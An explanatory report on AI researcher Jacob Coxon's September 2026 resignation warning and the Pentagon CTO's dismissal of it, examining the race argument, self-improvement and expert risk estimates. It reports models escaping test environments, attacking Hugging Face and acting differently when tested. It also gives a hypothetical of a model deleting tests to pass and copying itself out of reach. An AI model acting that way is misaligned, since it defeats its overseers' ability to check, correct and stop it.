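# The Pentagon technology chief's dismissal of Jacob Coxon's AI warning, September 2026

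## Who spoke, where and when

Late on Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The people building AI, he wrote, sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On Thursday 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, brought up the post at a defence industry conference in Washington and dismissed it. Such fears were a "doom loop", he said, and they had come together in "one well-written tweet". Bloomberg reported the remarks the same day. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.)

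Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's contract talks with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. The talks collapsed earlier in 2026 over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain military work. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court when Michael spoke, and it lost later that month, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Coxon's posts accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which Michael could have used against the company, but he did not do so in the remarks that reporters quoted.

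### Coxon and the companies he left

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's newly released Astra was one in September 2026. People who quit OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has since pitched itself as the more safety-minded of the two, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report. The companies are also commercial rivals, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, put Anthropic's likely valuation at close to $2 trillion and OpenAI's target at more than $1 trillion.

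Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next word of a text, such as the word after "the capital of France is", and the training program adjusts it slightly whenever the prediction is off. Through many repetitions over a vast body of text, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes the purpose of pretraining as raising a model's raw capability. So Coxon's job was to make models more powerful, not to study their dangers.

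Coxon is British and studied mathematics at Cambridge. He was a core contributor to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), a newswire story on the Chinese portal Phoenix. He spent most of his career at OpenAI. In an interview on Wednesday 9 September, which appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there must stay six months before their shares vest, so he left with none. He still holds equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he was accusing. He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

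Many headlines, including the one on a reprint of Bloomberg's story about Michael, call Coxon an "Anthropic researcher", but he had already left Anthropic when Michael spoke. The Axios headline calls him a "whistleblower", which is no more accurate, because Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the corners a company under pressure to race would have to cut later.

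### The terms of the warning

Coxon's main charge was that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs have outplayed every human for years, but they cannot draft a contract or design a drug. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in chess, law and chemistry at once.

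Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems better, which may speed up progress. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor at half the cost, and the successor, being more capable, might find the next saving sooner. Researchers call the full loop "recursive self-improvement". The loop speeds up only if each generation's gain in ability more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

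Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, a programmer who asks a model to get a faulty program through its tests wants a program that works. If the model deletes the tests so that none can fail, and leaves the program faulty, that is a small failure of alignment.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The example has not reached that point, because the programmer can still restore the tests and shut the model down. If the model had first copied itself to computers that nobody at the company could reach, shutting down the original would not stop the copies.

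### From Tuesday to Thursday

The posts went up late on Tuesday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Associated Press also gives Tuesday, and the journalist Andy Revkin had the full text in his newsletter by 10:39 that evening, Washington time. Nolan's article in Fortune gives Monday, but that looks like a mistake. The copy in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) shows that the "tweet" was a thread of seven short posts.

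People inside the industry had already voiced their worries publicly. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a blog post that racing towards self-improving models was risky. Coxon's thread spread much further. Axios put it at over 115 million views on Wednesday, and Bloomberg at more than 150 million by the time of its report on Michael. The Associated Press said the posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, which is probably too high, because X counts each display of a post as a view and one person can account for several.

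Fortune (2026) reported that within roughly 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The Trump administration, by contrast, had won unanimous support from the G20 countries the week before for guidelines that favour lighter regulation of AI. On the Friday, the president had answered questions about AI safety by stressing the need to stay ahead of China. When Michael responded to the post on Thursday, the administration he belonged to already had a settled position, and senators were already discussing the post.

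Michael spoke on the last day of the Emerging Technologies for Defense Conference and Exhibition, two days after Coxon's thread appeared on the opening day. The conference ran from 8 to 10 September at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, according to the listing in MassTech's *NDIA 2026 Emerging Technologies for Defense*. Its host, the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), is a non-profit whose members are companies and individuals in the defence field. The conference brings together officials, contractors, commercial technology firms and academics, and the NDIA site for the 2026 event offers one-to-one meetings between government and industry. The audience had come to hear what the Pentagon wants to buy. Michael had addressed the association before, giving a keynote in Washington in August 2025 and holding a media roundtable straight afterwards, as Vergun (2025) recorded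 in *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*.

### Emil Michael

Michael is Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a post that also makes him the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation, he called the technology role his main duty and described its mission as "advancing technological innovation". According to his official Department of War biography, *Emil Michael*, he is in charge of all the department's research, development and prototyping, and directly oversees the Missile Defense Agency and DARPA, which funds the military's most experimental research.

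President Trump nominated Emil Michael as under secretary of defense for research and engineering on Inauguration Day 2025. The Senate confirmed him that May by 54 votes to 43 (ExecutiveGov, *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*), and he took the oath on 20 May. The announcement of his swearing-in listed artificial intelligence first among the technologies he would push, ahead of autonomous systems, quantum computing, directed energy and hypersonics.

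His background is in business and law. He has a bachelor's degree from Harvard and a law degree from Stanford. As a White House Fellow he worked at the Pentagon as a special assistant to Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, and managed projects in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan. He later sat on the Defense Business Board, which advises the department on management. Between government posts he helped build several technology companies. The best known is Uber, where he was chief business officer from 2013 to 2017. According to the biography, he raised more than $20 billion there and helped create the company's self-driving car unit.

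At the Pentagon, Michael has led the effort to get the armed forces using AI faster. That work brought him into conflict with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted in a February profile of Michael that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified systems. Emails that a court later released show him negotiating directly with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, over the limits on military use. Constantin (2026) reported on the emails in July, in *Anthropic*. By the autumn, Michael was also a member of the president's "super intelligence" task force, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

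Michael is therefore well placed to describe what the military wants from AI companies and how those companies bargain. His biography does not list assessing whether advanced AI might escape human control among his duties, and this background does not make him an authority on that risk. His main task is getting new technology into service quickly, which gives him a reason to be impatient with calls to slow down.

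### On stage and afterwards

On Thursday, Michael gave an interview on the conference stage and then spoke at a roundtable with a small group of reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a report for the defence technology site DefenseScoop, shows most clearly which remarks he made at each. Vincent writes that Michael, asked about the lawsuits on stage, accused Anthropic of having shopped for a friendly court in California and said that the case before the federal appeals court in Washington mattered more.

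At the roundtable, Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military AI system from the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic".

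Michael almost certainly said the "doom loop" passage on stage. It comes from a Bloomberg report by Courtney McBride, which a trade publication for insurers reprinted in full as Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). McBride writes that Michael said the words "at a defense industry conference", and further down reports what he "later told reporters". The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) repeated the passage on 10 September, crediting Bloomberg, and 凤凰网 had a Chinese version online by 1:37 p.m. Washington time. Vincent reported on the same conference but did not quote the passage, so the best-known words of the episode seem to come from one reporter's account. McBride's version of the roundtable agrees closely with Vincent's, which is some reason to trust her on the rest.

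There appears to be no public recording or transcript of either session. This matters little for the "doom loop" line, because McBride quotes two full sentences. It matters more for Michael's claim that the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms Coxon described. McBride paraphrases that claim in a single sentence and does not say whether Michael made it on stage. Michael may have explained how a market would restrain a dangerous AI system, or he may have only named the three remedies.

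## What Coxon warned, step by step

The "well-written tweet" that Michael dismissed runs to about 340 words. In the copy that Revkin kept, Coxon announces his resignation, describes what AI systems will soon be able to do and reports what their builders believe. He then explains why they keep building anyway, calls this a "hubristic gamble", discusses how companies and countries might slow down together, and ends with an appeal to other researchers. He was writing for X and did not lay the thread out as a formal argument, so the reader has to fill in some of the steps. With those added, it goes like this:

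1. The leading AI companies are heading for systems that improve themselves.
2. These systems will soon be superhuman. They will be able to hack anything, transform whole fields very quickly, and acquire power and resources.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.
4. Competition stops any one company from slowing down on its own.
5. Private companies are therefore gambling with everyone's lives, and that gamble is not theirs to take.

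### Self-improvement, power and control

Coxon gave his reasons for thinking that self-improvement is close mostly in interviews. The fullest is Booth's (2026) interview for TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which The Bhutanese reprinted in full. Coxon said there that he left because things were obviously speeding up and were "not under control", not because of any single breakthrough. He saw the speed most clearly in mathematics. Booth gives the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced it had solved. OpenAI said about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for 88 hours. Coxon fears that if this trend continues and spreads to AI research, each advance will speed up the next.

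Much depends on that "if." A computer can check a mathematical proof with little computing power, so a model can fail thousands of times and try again. But testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes time and many expensive chips. Fast progress in mathematics is some evidence that AI research will speed up too, but it doesn't show by how much.

Coxon wrote that the systems could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", which is too strong if taken literally. Nobody can hack a disconnected computer from a distance, and a new drug needs years of trials however quickly someone designs it. But his argument doesn't need the literal reading, because a system would be dangerous enough if it could break into most of the computers that matter and gather money and machines faster than people could respond. The only evidence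 Coxon offered for this in the thread was his remark that everyone had seen the progress in each area. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* points out that he was describing a future generation of systems and did not think today's chatbots were about to wipe anyone out.

Ability alone does not make a system a threat. The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him on ability but doesn't explain why an AI system would kill us. A surgeon is able to kill a patient, but isn't a threat because we have good reason to trust the surgeon's aims. Coxon's case depends on our having no such reason to trust AI.

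Coxon never states in the thread that nobody can make these systems safe, but he assumes it in two places. He says the companies are trying to "speedrun alignment" (a speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible), and he asks researchers about starting "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things out and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. The score measures behaviour, so a model with the aims its developers intended can get the same marks as one that merely behaves well while someone is scoring it.

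In support of that second possibility, Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when they are being tested and that researchers deal with this every day. A model that can spot a safety test may behave better during it, so researchers can learn little from the result about how the model behaves the rest of the time. Coxon also pointed to that summer's incidents, above all the one in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

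Safety is also the subject furthest from his own work. His three years of pretraining research would have shown him first-hand how fast models were becoming more capable, but whether anyone can align them is a question for other specialists, several of whom work at the companies he left. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) obscures the difference between pretraining and safety work by introducing him as a former "safety researcher".

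Even if all this is right, an AI system that people cannot control would not necessarily kill everybody. It might do nothing worse than run up an enormous computing bill. Extinction would follow only if human survival got in the way of the system's aims and the system defeated everyone who tried to stop it. Coxon did not argue for either condition in the thread. He made his boldest claim to TIME, calling the escape of AI from human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act. He was vaguer about the final outcome, speaking of "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, puts the warning conditionally, writing that AI systems could become extraordinarily dangerous if developers fail to solve fundamental safety problems. Coxon's reasons support this conditional version best.

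### What the builders believe, and what is true

The most famous sentence of the thread is "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and Coxon put the date at the end of the decade. This is a claim about what a few thousand people believe, and one could settle it by asking them, provided they answered honestly. Their fear is a reason for everyone else to worry, but they may be wrong, so somebody still has to examine the technology to find out whether it could kill everyone.

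Coxon makes both claims. He states as fact that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," but the thread contains very little technical evidence for this and relies mostly on the beliefs of the people building AI.

News reports changed the sentence in different ways. Axios' headline, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), replaced the builders with "insiders" at one company and "believe" with "warn", so a hurried reader comes away with a claim about AI rather than about what its builders believe. The Associated Press was more cautious. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) wrote that Coxon warned that "some working on AI development" think it could threaten human life. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote of the "teams" that build AI. Fortune went furthest from the original in the headline of a commentary by its AI reporter, Emily Forlini. *An ex-Anthropic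 researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) leaves out the builders and attributes the claim to Coxon alone.

Some versions of the claim are easier to defend than others. Some people working on AI do believe it, since Coxon did and a current Anthropic researcher publicly agreed with him. If "the people building AI" means all or nearly all of them, the claim is false by Coxon's own account, because he writes in his next post that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Most likely, the belief is common among senior people and at Anthropic, and less widespread elsewhere.

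"Could" is just as vague. It covers both a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance, and Coxon gave no figure in the thread.

He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to more fear in private. Open Magazine notes that outsiders have no way to check this. His account may also be more reliable for Anthropic than for OpenAI. He told TIME that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its people leaked more. This made its executives' real views harder to discern.

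When Booth told him that the journalist Taylor Lorenz had called his posts "sanctimonious doomer posting", Coxon replied that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the chief executives had said such things in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon's reply is a fair answer to the charge of being a crank, but the statement gives no date for extinction and no estimate of its likelihood, so it cannot support the part of his warning about the end of the decade.

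### The race argument

Coxon himself raised the objection that the builders would stop if they truly believed this. He answered with the race argument, that each developer keeps going despite the danger because a rival would overtake it if it stopped.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down. The market for the technology is worth 100 points. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company would lose 100 points in a disaster, which has a probability of 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. A company's payoff is its share of the market minus the probability of disaster times the loss. If both slow down, each company's payoff is 50 − (0.05 × 100) = 45.

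| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A −5, B 75 |
| **A races** | A 75, B −5 | A 25, B 25 |

If B slows down, A gets 45 by slowing down too and 75 by racing. If B races, A gets −5 by slowing down and 25 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both companies race and each gets 25, when each would have got 45 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies understand the danger, which is why The Next Web described the situation as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

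But the result depends on how bad the disaster is. Whatever B does, racing wins A an extra 40 points of market and adds 10 percentage points of risk. If A would lose 100 points in a disaster, the added risk lowers its expected gain by only 10 points, so it should race. If A would lose more than 400 points, the added risk outweighs the added market, so it should slow down. The death of everyone, including the company's own staff and shareholders, would surely be a loss of more than four times the value of any market. A company that believed Coxon's warning and gave it full weight would therefore not race in this example, so commercial rivalry alone does not explain why people who fear extinction keep building.

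Coxon had a different explanation for each company. He told TIME that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. In the example, these people would act as though a disaster meant losing 100 points when the true loss is in the thousands.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Suppose company A considers company B reckless and estimates a 30% chance of disaster if B races alone. A thinks joining the race would lower the risk to 25%, because the more careful company might win. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger A's reason to race. If B thinks the same of A, both race for the sake of safety, although they cannot both be the more careful company. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who posted in support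 of Coxon, cited both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as motives.

The two motives call for different remedies. A company that races for profit is tempted to break any agreement to slow down, because it gains most when only its rival complies, but a company that races out of fear of a reckless rival is not. Suppose a disaster counts as −1,000 points and A still has a low opinion of B. If B races, A gets −290 by slowing down and −200 by racing, so it races. If B slows down, A gets 0 by slowing down too and −60 by racing, so A will slow down if it has good evidence that B has done so.

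A company can therefore use the race argument to justify carrying on only if slowing down would not stop its rival and would lose the company most of its influence over how the technology turns out. It must also be true that the companies cannot reach an agreement that each can check, and that even if they could, a third developer, perhaps in another country, would take the lead.

Coxon doubted parts of this himself. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. A company that overestimates its rivals' determination to race may be racing a competitor that would gladly have slowed down. He also wrote that he was optimistic about coordination, because "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable. But he did not think the world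 was on track to prevent a global race.

This is consistent with his claim that the companies are trapped, because a company that cannot slow down alone may still be able to slow down together with others. People could therefore change the competition he describes.

### Whose gamble it is

Coxon's conclusion is partly moral. He wrote that entering the "endgame" is a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program). Unlike a person who bets their own savings and harms mainly themselves, a company that builds superintelligence risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed to the gamble, most of whom would gain little if it succeeded.

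Anthropic's defenders can reply that if others are racing anyway, a careful company that drops out also gambles with other people's lives, because it leaves the outcome to careless ones. Nobody has asked the public about that gamble either. Coxon's thread answers this briefly. Anyone who tries to solve alignment at racing speed, he wrote, should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He puts the burden on the companies to show that slowing down together wouldn't work, and thinks they have not done so. He and the colleagues who stayed probably disagree mainly about how much of that burden the companies should carry.

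Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but the next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The two statements are compatible because he was accusing Anthropic of joining a race that nobody should be running, which a company can do while keeping all its own safety rules. He worried that pressure to race might later make a company "skip steps in the oversight process". Huamani reported him as claiming that the companies care more about beating competitors than about safety, a cruder charge than anything in the thread.

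### What he asked for

Coxon directly addressed only researchers at AI companies. He urged them to think about what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead, but Coxon did not ask anyone to resign. He also did not specify which conditions he meant.

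Coxon told TIME that he talked to many colleagues before leaving and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. He said they stayed out of "almost resignation", having accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. This is the race argument applied to one person. A single researcher who quits barely slows a company down, so quitting can look pointless. The argument is weaker when many researchers make the same demand at once, as more than a thousand had done in the July petition.

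Coxon asked the companies, "at minimum", for an agreement not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. This is his most concrete proposal, but it is still hard to apply, because an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training software is already using AI to build AI. Coxon did not say how to distinguish ordinary use from forbidden acceleration, or who would check.

He made no direct request to governments in the thread, but he wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". States would presumably have to impose such a ban, since a company could not impose it on foreign rivals. He did not say which states, for how long, or how they would bring China in. His own plans hint at what he finds useful, since he told WIRED that he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency agency, according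 to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

Forlini's commentary appeared in Fortune on the afternoon of 10 September, the day Michael spoke. She complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling it what to do. He had not named a project to shut down or a leader who should go, proposed legislation, or published emails or screenshots that showed executives ignoring a danger. She quoted two other journalists who agreed. Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. But Forlini credited Coxon with making it easier for other researchers to speak.

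She was right about the lack of detail but went too far when she wrote that he "doesn't say" what should be done. He mentions pacing agreements and a temporary ban in the thread, and TIME had published his minimum request to companies the day before. But neither the thread nor the request gives an ordinary reader anything to do.

The demand for documents only partly fits Coxon's complaint, which was about the race itself. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so in Anthropic's case there may be no incriminating email to publish. He does not appear to have answered Forlini directly, although he was still giving interviews a week later, when he appeared in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). His reply to Lorenz in TIME addressed the word "doomer" but not her request for proof. That request is most reasonable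 for his claim that executives are more afraid in private than they admit. He did not describe any such conversation in the thread, though he could have done so without naming the speaker.

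## Whether AI developers believe it, and how far their word counts

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

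Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no such plan deserves more weight than his 10% estimate. His job is to find one, so he would know if it existed, and Anthropic is about to sell shares and has little to gain from his saying that it doesn't. He gave no reasoning for the 10%, and leading an alignment team does not prove that someone can forecast extinction.

Hubinger also allowed more time than Coxon did, until 2036 rather than the end of this decade. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he said in a follow-up that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), reporting for CNN, misreported his "more than 10%" as "under 10%".

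Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. Benthall (2026) asked what could be about as bad as extinction, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. It's a fair question, because people agree more easily that an outcome might happen when it is described vaguely.

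Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff see unreleased models and internal test results, so their concern may reflect evidence that outsiders lack. But people who already feared AI founded Anthropic, and early recruits tend to be senior by now, so the pattern may reflect whom the company hired more than the technology itself. Marks gave no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

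Support also came from other companies, in posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who had taken in the stakes.

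Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the most careful statement of the week. On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. His main reason was AI self-improvement. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems that could do all of AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He gave a mechanism for the risk and admitted that the timing was uncertain, and neither Coxon in his thread nor Hubinger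 in his post did as much.

The companies gave no probabilities. Anthropic told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". It also said it wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to Hubinger's follow-up and did not disown his first post. The software blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. By the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying "We need to slow down" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

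### Volunteers and surveys

Insiders who disagreed are harder to find. The Next Web wrote that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, some at effectively zero, but it named none of them. An employee who thinks the fear is overblown has little reason to contradict colleagues in public just before the company sells shares, so an employee's silence is only weak evidence that they agree.

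The supportive posts don't show what most developers think either, because the people who posted chose to speak. Suppose two companies employ 2,000 researchers between them and ten post in support. It could be that 100 are afraid and one in ten of them posted, or that all 2,000 are afraid and one in 200 posted. The July petition for pacing AI development has many more signatures but the same weakness, and people could sign it without expecting anyone to die.

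A survey is better evidence if it invites people regardless of their opinions. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent also answered one of three other questions about extinction or a similar outcome, and the median was 5% for two of those questions and 10% for the third.

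The question that got 10% asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a wider one that includes it, so the respondents' numbers were evidently rough. The researchers who ran the survey warned, in a quote in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, that expert predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth". Gizmodo's headline still presents a median opinion as the actual chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected on other grounds, linking the survey to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. Critics of the movement say this focus draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

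Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, ahead of a summit on the subject. Their median estimate was 25%. People who chose to work on the danger would be expected to give a higher figure than other researchers, whether because they know more or because they were more worried to begin with.

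The 2023 survey is good evidence that Coxon's fear is not a fringe belief. It doesn't support his date, because we can infer almost nothing about 2030 from a 5% chance in the long run, or even within a century. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An expert could agree with that and still answer 5% in the survey. The survey is also three years old, and most of its respondents did not work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the people Coxon was talking about.

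### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Hubinger's 10% is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly he believes that extinction will happen. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash by counting the crashes of many similar drivers, but Hubinger had nothing to count, since superintelligence has never existed and humanity has never died out. Someone who sincerely holds his estimate should be about as worried as if they were drawing one ball from a bag of ten in which one ball meant extinction. Another researcher can look at the same facts and say 1% without miscalculating.

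People can still act on such a number. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, but would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. With about 8 billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 10% expects the rule to save 0.10 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 80 million lives. At 1%, the expected saving is 8 million lives, and at 0.1% it is 800,000. So people who say 10% or 1% should support the rule, and people who say 0.1% should oppose it. The break-even point is 0.125%, or one in 800. Legislators would only need to know whether the risk is clearly above that, not whether Hubinger's figure is right.

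The same sum can be done with a made-up number, so the basis for the number matters. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that the lack of past cases does not rule out analysis, because researchers can study mechanisms and test parts of the argument. But a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it. Hubinger's post includes neither. A post on X leaves little room, but a number that millions of people then repeated needed more support.

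Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can mean enormous uncertainty, while outsiders think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The outsiders' reaction seems reasonable to me, since great uncertainty about whether a plane will crash is also a reason to stay off it.

Speakers also attach their numbers to different events, so nobody should average them or rank them by how frightened they sound.

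| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Long run | 5% (median) |
| AI safety figures surveyed in February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | The next year | About 10% |
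| Christiano, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or other serious disruption of a person's life by misaligned AI | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |

Christiano's figures come from a lecture in Toronto two months after Coxon resigned. Constantin (2026) reported the lower one in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano told the audience "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. His figures are the only ones in the table that fall wholly within Coxon's deadline, but a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

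Christiano also spoke of "a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, presented this as perhaps the best odds over the next year or so. But in the passage Wilkins quotes, Christiano set no time limit and was describing what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

### Whether the fear is advertising

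Axios reported that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large, established companies could cope with. Warning that a machine might end the world implies that it is very capable, and investors pay for capability. The suspicion was natural because Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale.

Coxon's best answer is that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he also had OpenAI shares, so his posts may have made him richer if talk of doom raises the price of every leading AI company. However, he had also called OpenAI irresponsible and asked for limits on its most ambitious work. Someone after money would more likely have kept quiet for two months and collected the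 Anthropic shares as well.

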